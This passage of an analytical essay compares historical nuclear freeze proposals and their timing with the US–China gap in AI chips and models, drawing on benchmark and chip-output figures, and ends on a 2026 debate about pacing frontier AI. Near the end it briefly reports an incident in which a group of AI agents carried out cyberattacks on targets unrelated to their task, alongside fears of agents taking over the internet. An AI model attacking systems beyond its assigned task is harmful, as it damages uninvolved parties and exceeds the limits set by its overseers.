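| Soviet strategic freeze, May 1982 and October 1983 | New ICBMs nearly all in place, next ones in development | MX, Trident II and B-1 in development | United States refused |
| Russian offer to keep the New START limits, September 2025 | Mostly complete, by Russian figures | New missile, submarine and bomber not yet in service | United States refused |

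### The American proposal of 1964

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the number and characteristics of their strategic missiles, bombers and defences. According to the National Academies, the Soviet Union refused because a freeze would lock it into strategic inferiority. In 1982 Reagan argued that a freeze would do the same to the United States.

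The Soviet complaint about the level of forces was correct, since the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles. The timing was also bad for Moscow, because a freeze would have stopped development of the SS-9 and SS-11, the missiles that would fill most of its silos by the end of the decade.

However, the American cycle had not just peaked when Johnson offered to stop. The United States was far ahead, but the Air Force did not finish installing its 1,000 Minutemen until 1967, and a freeze on missile characteristics would probably have ruled out the MIRVed missiles that came next. A week later Moscow proposed that both countries scrap all their bombers, a weapon in which the United States had a large lead.

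The Soviet Union got what it wanted by refusing the freeze, and within eight years it had more missile launchers than the United States. But refusing also meant a decade of construction and an American MIRV programme that a freeze might have prevented.

### The test halts of 1958 and 1985

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but said it might resume if the United States and Britain kept testing. It had finished an intensive series of tests nine days earlier. The United States was about to start its own series, called Hardtack, with 35 explosions in the Pacific. President Dwight Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick and went ahead with the series.

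The Soviet announcement in March fits the timing claim better than any other case, yet the Soviet Union was behind at the time. The United States had carried out about twice as many tests, and in April Eisenhower's scientific advisers told him that a halt after the Hardtack test series would favor the United States. On 22 August, four days after the last Pacific explosion, he offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. This offer suited the United States as much as the March announcement had suited the Soviet Union.

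Both countries tested heavily in the weeks that remained, and the Soviet Union continued until 3 November. Neither tested again until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Although both offers were self-serving, they produced a halt of almost three years.

Mikhail Gorbachev announced the second Soviet testing halt in July 1985. It would run from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, to the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration replied that the Soviet Union had sped up its testing beforehand and had largely finished the tests for its new missiles, while the United States still had to test warheads for its own. It also argued that a country that relied on nuclear weapons had to keep testing them.

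The deployment schedules partly support this reply. The Soviet Union began fielding the SS-25 in 1985, while Trident II was still five years away. The evidence that the Soviet Union rushed its tests before the halt is weaker. It carried out 27 tests in 1984 and ten in 1985 before the halt, a slower pace overall, though several of the ten came in the final weeks.

Gorbachev's next steps are harder to explain as timing. He extended the halt repeatedly while the United States carried out more than 20 tests, and the Soviet Union did not resume testing until February 1987. In 1986 he also let American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. If he had only wanted to embarrass Washington after finishing a test series, a few months would have been enough. Each further month kept Soviet weapons designers from doing work that their American counterparts were free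 to do.

### The Soviet freeze calls of 1982 and 1983

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, made the first of these offers on 16 March 1982, six days after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution. His offer concerned the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile with three warheads. He said the Soviet Union would stop deploying SS-20s in its European territory as long as NATO made no practical preparations to deploy the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile.

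The White House replied that the Soviet Union already had 300 missiles with 900 warheads, more than NATO had expected when it decided in 1979 to deploy its own missiles (Reagan Library, 1982). The offer did not cover missiles east of the Urals, many of which could still reach Western Europe. Edwin Meese, a White House counsellor, compared Brezhnev to a football team that is 50 points ahead two-thirds of the way through a game and wants to "freeze the score". NZPA-Reuter's *West sees Soviet missile freeze as propaganda ploy*, which reported the remark, also quoted an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies. He agreed that the offer was partly propaganda but thought Moscow might also be trying to speed up negotiations, because it had "an awful lot to lose" if they failed.

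Meese was right that Moscow was ahead, since NATO had nothing comparable in the field. But Moscow also had reason to worry, because NATO was due to begin deploying 572 missiles, including the fast Pershing IIs, in late 1983. A government can propose a freeze both because it is ahead and because it fears what its rival will deploy next.

In May Brezhnev extended the idea to strategic weapons. According to the National Academies, he wanted both sides to freeze their numbers as soon as talks began and to limit modernization "to the utmost". This wording suited the Soviet programme better than Forsberg's did, because the ICBM upgrade was unfinished and a limit on modernization would have been easier to interpret loosely than a ban. Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, objected that the United States was at a disadvantage and that a freeze might tempt the Soviet Union into nuclear blackmail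 or even a first strike.

In October 1983 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, made a proposal to the United Nations that was much closer to Forsberg's. It would have stopped the build-up of all kinds of nuclear weapons and delivery vehicles, the deployment of new types, all nuclear tests and the production of material for warheads, with "effective verification". By then the Soviet Union had almost finished upgrading its 1970s missiles, so a freeze suited it even better than in May 1982. But the freeze would also have cancelled the SS-24 and the SS-25, which were in testing.

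The proposal got little attention in the United States because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner a month earlier. In December the General Assembly adopted it over the opposition of the United States and 18 other countries.

Some critics go further and treat the whole freeze as a Soviet idea. Huessy, in *The Soviets proposed the freeze because their nuclear forces were already modernized*, writes that American campaigners united to support a Soviet call. But Forsberg wrote her memorandum in 1980, and voters in western Massachusetts approved a freeze that November. Moscow had already offered to halt missiles in Europe, but Brezhnev did not call for a strategic freeze until a year and a half after that vote. The Soviet government took up an American proposal when it suited Soviet interests.

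### Russia's offer to keep the New START limits

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its only permitted extension ran out on 5 February 2026. On 22 September 2025 President Vladimir Putin said Russia would keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* (Liang, 2025) reports that he also said the arrangement would fail if the United States upset the balance, for example with missile interceptors in space. He did not offer to restore the treaty's inspections and data exchanges, which Russia had stopped.

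Russia and the United States were at different points in their cycles. In December 2020 Putin had said that more than 85 per cent of Russia's strategic nuclear forces were modern. *Overselling and Underperforming* (Trachtenberg 2021) contrasts that figure with American missiles, submarines and bombers, which were all ageing at the same time. The United States was developing a new ICBM (Sentinel), a new submarine (the Columbia class) and a new bomber (the B-21), but none had entered service when Putin spoke. Huessy makes the 1982 charge about this situation too.

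The Russian percentage measures how new the weapons are, and Russia may still have fewer of them than it wants. Baev (2025), in *Arms Control Putin-Style Goes Nowhere*, thinks the offer came from weakness. Only Russia's new submarines were arriving more or less on schedule. The Sarmat, a heavy ICBM meant to replace the SS-18, failed a test in September 2024 and, by Baev's account, exploded early in another in November 2025. Ukraine had destroyed about a dozen Russian bombers in June 2025, and Russia was building only a couple of Tu-160 bombers a year.

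Baev suspects that the Russian arsenal had shrunk well below the limits and that Putin wanted to hide it. The American government, by contrast, assessed in January 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, according to *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University. Without inspections, outsiders cannot easily tell which is right.

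#### What the United States would have given up

The offer limited numbers but did not restrict modernization, so the lock-in objection of 1982 does not directly apply. The United States could have replaced each Minuteman with a Sentinel under it. The Arms Control Association's *Getting the Most Out of New START Before It Expires* argued that a one-year extension would help the American programme, because a decision to enlarge the programme would add to its cost and delays.

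The United States would have given up uploading, which means putting stored warheads back on missiles that carry fewer than they can hold. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider 2026) cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate that without limits the United States could deploy 3,570 warheads and Russia 2,475. Measured from the limit of 1,550, the United States would have given up about 2,000 possible warheads and Russia about 900. The real differences are somewhat smaller because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead whatever it carried. On these figures, Putin had a good reason to want the limits kept that had little to do with a Russian peak.

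Schneider, a former Pentagon official who opposed the extension, doubts that uploading would put the United States ahead, because he thinks the estimate misses up to 2,000 Russian warheads. He still wanted to upload to close the gap. Dodge and Payne (2025), in *Putin's New START Offer*, also opposed the extension because it would block uploading, a cheap and quick option. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiators of New START, told senators in February 2026 that Russia could sprint ahead if both sides began adding warheads. If Gottemoeller is right, the extension would have protected the United States.

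#### The American refusal

President Donald Trump first said that Putin's offer to extend New START's deployment limits for one year sounded like a good idea. His government sent no formal reply, and on 5 February 2026 he wrote that American experts should work on a "new, improved and modernized" treaty instead. *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (Antonov, Trevelyan and Landay, 2026) reported this as a rejection.

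Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the official reasons the next day. The main reason in DiNanno (2026), *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*, is that China was expanding its arsenal outside any treaty and was on course for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. DiNanno also complained that the limits did not cover Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons, or new weapons such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile. This resembles the critics' complaint in 1982 about Soviet air defences, because in both cases the weapons that a freeze left out would have gone on changing the balance.

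In *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, Weaver (2025) considered the case for an extension but advised against it. It might have delayed any Russian uploading, reassured some allies and given China less reason to speed up its build-up. But Weaver thought that deterring Russia and China together would eventually require more American warheads than the treaty allowed, and that waiting another year would make the increase harder.

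Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect New START's limits as long as the United States did. In July Gennady Gatilov, the Russian envoy in Geneva, blamed Washington for the treaty's end but acknowledged that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, according to Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026). The American and Russian presidents met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). By December the United States and Russia had not begun negotiating a replacement for New START.

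#### Putin's motives

A Russian foreign ministry official explained to the United Nations that keeping the status quo would prevent an arms race (Vorontsov 2025). Benson (2025) reported two other opinions in The Moscow Times. Podvig, whose work on Soviet missiles is cited above, called the offer "a general mood-setting initiative", and John Erath of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought it was a way to look cooperative without compromising on Ukraine.

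Putin's record weakens the timing explanation. In *Beware Russia Bearing Arms Control Gifts* (Wired-Gov, 2025), Pranay Vaddi, an arms control official under President Joe Biden, urged the American government to ask why the offer came when it did. But he also noted that Putin reportedly raised an extension with Trump in 2017 and quickly agreed to one with Biden in 2021. Putin has wanted the same limits for eight years, at different stages of his own programme, so he probably values them for reasons beyond timing. The offer came in September 2025 because the treaty was about to expire.

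### Offers from behind

Some freeze proposals came from the side that was about to field new weapons, and would have halted those weapons before they were deployed. In April 1970, shortly before the first Minuteman IIIs went on alert, the US Senate called on Nixon to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union immediately suspend work on all strategic weapons. In 1984 the Democratic Party promised that, if it won the presidency, it would propose a temporary halt, starting in January 1985, to the testing of new ballistic missiles and the deployment of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles, among other things.

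Neither proposal became a government's offer. Nixon did not act on the resolution, and Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, lost the election. Legislators and parties out of power do not have to answer to their armed forces for cancelling a programme, so these examples show only that a freeze could attract people on the side that would give up more.

Governments that are behind do offer restraint, but they usually ask for reductions. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned NATO missiles, part of the American pipeline, if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20s and older intermediate-range missiles it already had. The Jackson–Warner resolution followed the same logic by putting equal reductions before a freeze.

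China takes a similar position now. It has traditionally refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls on all three countries, as well as Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces. Beijing could object, as Moscow did in 1964, that a freeze would lock in its disadvantage.

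### What so few cases can show

In all six cases the proposer could at least plausibly expect the freeze to restrict it less than its rival. If governments chose their dates without regard to advantage, and half of all dates favoured each side, all six would favour the proposer once in 64 times. But these offers are not a random sample, because they are famous partly for being called unfair by the other side. Offers that suited both sides tend to become agreements, as the launcher limits of 1972 did, and so are left off such a list. A proper test would also have to count the peaks at which governments offered nothing.

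Even with more cases, it would be hard to tell whether leaders time their offers to lock in an advantage, because a leader who sincerely wants to stop testing will also find the generals easier to persuade after a test series than before one. What the proposer would give up and what it does after a refusal are better evidence. The Soviet Union resumed testing six months after its 1958 announcement, but it kept to its 1985 halt for a year and a half without getting anything in return. Gromyko's terms would have cancelled two Soviet ICBMs, whereas Brezhnev's SS-20 offer would have required him to give up little.

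A refusal also has to be judged against what happens without the agreement. Experts whom Antonov and colleagues consulted thought that the United States and Russia could each deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years. By accepting Putin's offer, the United States would have given up at most the first year of that increase. If Washington did not plan to add warheads during that year, it turned down a promise of Russian restraint to keep an option it was not going to use. The promise was worth less without inspections, but Washington could have demanded them in return.

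When two countries' weapons cycles are out of step, even a government that sincerely wants a freeze has no neutral date to propose. It can wait until its rival has the advantage, which few governments could defend at home, or propose a date that looks self-serving. Critics will therefore often be right that an offer comes at a convenient time for the government making it, whether or not that government intends to keep its word.

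## Are American and Chinese AI chips and models out of step?

By most measures, American and Chinese AI chips and models are not out of step in the way the missile programmes were. Missile leads could alternate because each side fielded a new generation while the other was still developing its own. In AI, American firms have led almost the whole time. Chinese chips trail by three to four years and Chinese models by roughly four to eight months. The main evidence for alternating leads is a scoreboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes.

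An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numerical settings. Developers set these in a training run, a computation that takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Inference is running the finished model for users. Compute is the amount of calculation, or of chips, available for training or inference. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached.

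An AI chip generation is a new design that replaces its predecessor at the top of the maker's range. Two numbers give a rough idea of how good a chip is. The first is how many calculations it can do each second, measured in PFLOPS (millions of billions per second), which is higher when the chip stores each number in four bits (FP4) than in eight (FP8). The second is memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can fetch data, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s). The fastest chips fetch their data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory right beside the processor.

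### The chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. China's leading designer is Huawei, whose Ascend chips increasingly come from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared the two companies' products in September 2026. The table mostly follows its dates and figures, with calculation speeds at FP4:

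| Date | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H100 | |
| Late 2024 | B200: 8 TB/s | |
| 2025 | B300: 13.5 PFLOPS, 8 TB/s | Ascend 910C: 3.2 TB/s |
| Early 2026 | | Ascend 950PR: 2 PFLOPS, 1.6 TB/s |
| Late 2026 | Rubin: 22 TB/s | Ascend 950DT: 2 PFLOPS, 4 TB/s |
| Early 2027 | | Ascend 960DT: 9.6 TB/s |
| 2028 | Feynman, with stacked processors | Ascend 970 (late in the year): 14.4 TB/s |
| 2030 | | First Ascend with stacked processors |

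In September 2025 Huawei planned to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027, according to Caixin Global (2025). A year later it moved up the release of its next chips by several quarters, according to Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026). The 960DT, the version for training and inference, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

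The size of Huawei's lag depends on what one compares, as the nuclear balance did in 1982. At FP8 the Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so Huawei is about four years behind. The Ascend 970 should come close to the B200 in late 2028, again four years later. The lag is shorter in memory bandwidth, where the 960DT would overtake the B200 a little over two years after the B200 appeared. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will stay three to four years behind overall until at least 2030.

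A chipmaker can stay the same number of years behind a rival while the gap in performance grows. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as many calculations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to do about 17.5 times as many as Huawei's best by 2027.

#### Limits on manufacturing

American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. SMIC's best process in mass production therefore fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits about 224 million. Huawei can make up for this by putting more silicon into each chip, but larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect. It also plans to stack processors on top of one another, but Nvidia should do so two years earlier and with denser layers.

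In 2026 Huawei's tightest limit is memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, and its median estimate of the year's output shows how much Huawei depends on makeshift supplies:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
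| Ascend 910C | Leftover stock and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei should make 1.5 million chips in 2026, nearly twice the 800,000 it made in 2025. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips in 2025 and should sell 5.9 million in 2026. To combine number and quality, Epoch AI converts each company's output into the number of H100s with the same rated performance. On that scale, Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output will be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations put the share at 5 per cent for 2025, 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027. It used these figures to argue for keeping export controls, but it also assumed that Huawei would make more chips than Epoch AI expects.

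If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would still be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be at most 18 per cent of Nvidia's 2028 output.

Other companies on both sides make AI chips. Google's Ironwood, available to its cloud customers from November 2025, does about 4.6 PFLOPS at FP8, and Amazon's Trainium3, available from December 2025, does about 2.5, compared with 1 for Huawei's Ascend 950. In China, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all increasing production, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

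#### How the chips perform in use

Rated performance may overstate Nvidia's lead for some jobs. The Chinese company MiniMax said in December 2026 that its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens (pieces of words) per second on each Ascend 950DT, as many as rival models produce on Nvidia's GB300, which contains the B300. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reported that the model saves scarce HBM by keeping some of its working data on ordinary solid-state drives. MiniMax is making a claim about its own product and comparing different models on different chips, so M4 may account for some of the speed. But the claim fits the chips' specifications, because producing text depends more on memory bandwidth than on calculation speed, and Epoch AI estimates that the 950DT may offer as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

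Training is harder for Huawei. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei connects up to 8,192 chips into one system, compared with 72 for Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks this could narrow the difference, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell by how much.

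#### Installed compute and trade

China's share of the stock of AI chips was larger than Huawei's share of yearly production because Chinese companies had also bought or smuggled Nvidia chips. In May 2025, about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters known to Epoch AI was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China, though Epoch AI's count covered only a fraction of the world's clusters.

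The US has been less consistent in restricting sales of finished chips than of chipmaking machines and HBM. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, an improved version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Huawei has still gained ground in China. Its executive Xu Zhijun said in autumn 2026 that its Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, according to Jiemian News, a Chinese business outlet. This may be due more to restrictions on Nvidia than to buyers' preferences, since Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. Huawei is also looking for customers abroad, including in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

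### The models

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have released most of the frontier models. Their leading Chinese competitors are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Most of the Chinese models in the table below are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

The numbers in brackets are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The scores for Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 are outside estimates by the independent analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

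| Period | American releases | Chinese releases |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March (145); o3, April (147) | DeepSeek-R1, January (139) |
| July–December 2025 | GPT-5, August (150); Gemini 3 Pro, November (154); Claude Opus 4.5, November (150); GPT-5.2, December (152) | Qwen3 Thinking, July (145); Kimi K2 Thinking, November (145); DeepSeek-V3.2, December (145) |
| January–April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February; GPT-5.4, March; Claude Mythos Preview, April, restricted access (161) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April |
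| May–July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, May; Claude Fable 5, June (160); GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GLM-5.2, June; Kimi K3, July (156) |

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

The lag moved within that range in the second half of 2025. Qwen3 Thinking, which Alibaba released on 25 July, scored between Gemini 2.5 Pro (31 March) and o3 (16 April), so it was between three and four months behind. Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November, got almost the same score. By then the lag had grown to about seven months, because no better Chinese model had come out in between. These estimates are rough, since the uncertainty in Kimi K2 Thinking's score is about two points either way, which is nearly two months of progress at the frontier.

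### Measuring the lag

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, runs its own tests. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing known as item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)).

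CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, so it can compare models that took different sets of tasks. It gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

On CAISI's θ scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80 per cent of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro's expected success rate is about 22 per cent.

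CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was similar to GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that were not public, so developers could not have trained their models on those two. On one of them, which tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent, Opus 4.6 60 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent.

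CAISI's estimate also has weaknesses. It uses nine current benchmarks and gives one-fifth of the weight to cybersecurity, where DeepSeek V4 Pro did especially badly. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, although it publishes its scores and describes its method.

Later Chinese models came closer to American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity alone, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes a similar trend found by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). On narrow cybersecurity tasks, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed American ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

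A model can match an older one on average and still lag behind it on some tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The most capable American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41, and Kimi K3 did so on none. The assessment was preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall score came from that one benchmark.

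Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, gives the smallest gap. Its *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) put the American lead at less than three months, down from more than a year. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the company's Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights itself, and in July 2026 it gave 58 per cent to work by AI agents and short programming tasks, so its index measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. Lags from different years are also hard to compare, because the index used seven tests in mid-2025 and the version in the company's *AI 趋势* uses nine, almost all of them different.

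| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Artificial Analysis | Leading Chinese and American models, mid-2025 | Under 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
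| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

All of these measure how long ago an American model was as good as the Chinese one is now. A freeze also makes it important how long China would need to reach the present American level, which is usually longer. From the trends of July 2026, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement.

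The lag may also be growing again. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

### The evidence that leads alternate

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives the strongest evidence that the lead alternates. It concluded that American and Chinese models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", according to Business Today (2026). DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and by March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent.

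The finding uses scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer (Fortune, 2026). Many everyday questions are easy enough for several models to answer well, so a model can win votes with its style even if another is better at hard tasks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 143 a month earlier.

Other reports of a vanishing gap also use percentages. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 per cent for June 2026, and the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent in October. A percentage gap shrinks when a test becomes too easy for both sides. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 because both scored above 95 per cent.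 On the private software test, it was 34 points behind.

### Models that the public cannot use

A developer may have a model for months before its release date. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got it on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, a similar model, on 9 June. The date assigned to this generation of models can therefore vary by three and a half months, which is almost as long as some estimates of the whole Chinese lag.

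When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been public for five weeks, but Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months. In July scaling01 suspected the American companies had also finished training their next models and were holding them back. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies do more safety testing before release, so release dates could understate their lead by another month.

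### A lag that moves in steps

Chips fit the model's case of a constant lag. Nvidia's new designs come about every two years (2022, late 2024, late 2026 and, as planned, 2028), so G = 24 months. Huawei's lag is three to four years (L = 36 to 48 months). L/G is therefore between 1.5 and 2, and on any date the United States is one or two generations ahead. Nvidia's Rubin and Huawei's Ascend 950DT are both due in late 2026, and Feynman and the Ascend 970 in 2028. In 1982 the Soviet Union had a new generation of weapons and the United States did not, whereas Huawei's new chips arrive at about the same time as Nvidia's but are several years less advanced.

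For models, the answer depends on what counts as a generation. If every new record on Epoch AI's index counts, the United States produced a new generation about every three months between September 2024 and November 2025. With China four to eight months behind, the United States would always be one to three generations ahead. Each new record adds about three and a half points, close to the uncertainty in a single model's score, so the month chosen for a freeze would make little difference.

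A generation could also mean a much bigger jump, such as the one from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. If jumps like that come every two years and China is six months behind, then China is a generation behind for the first six months of each cycle and level for the other eighteen, but still never ahead. A freeze just after an American jump would leave China a generation behind, while one a year later would leave it level.

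The lead changes hands within each country. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek have all held the Chinese lead, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have taken turns holding the American one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts the changing group of Chinese leaders with three American frontier companies.

The United States leads China in both AI chips and models, but its lead in models is smaller. One reason is that Chinese companies have trained models on Nvidia chips as well as Chinese ones. Another may be distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. This lets the company follow closely without much compute, but it will find it harder to overtake. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder thought the weak cybersecurity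 results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fitted the accusation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate China's home-grown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, and doubt that a lag measured while American companies are racing would stay the same if those companies slowed down.

Chip and model cycles are both short compared with missile cycles. Gray put the lead time for a major strategic weapon at ten years or more, and the Minuteman III and the MX entered service 16 years apart. At recent rates, ten years would bring about five chip generations and around 40 new model records. The first SALT agreement took two and a half years to negotiate, long enough for one chip generation and about ten model records.

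## Would any date for an AI freeze favour one side?

American companies lead in both chips and models, so a joint freeze on any date in the near future would begin with the United States ahead. Because China's lag changes in small steps, the choice of date would affect the size of the American lead but not who holds it. Whether China could then catch up would depend on what the freeze stopped.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

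On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet.

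He called his proposal "pacing" and said it did not mean halting training or technical progress. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the rate of progress, and finally their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

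Amodei wrote that any slowdown by American companies that China did not match was "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states, chiefly China (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If the companies gave up more than that lead, he expected Chinese projects to pull ahead and become able to dominate democracies militarily. He also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and distillation.

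By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development.

#### The Chinese objection

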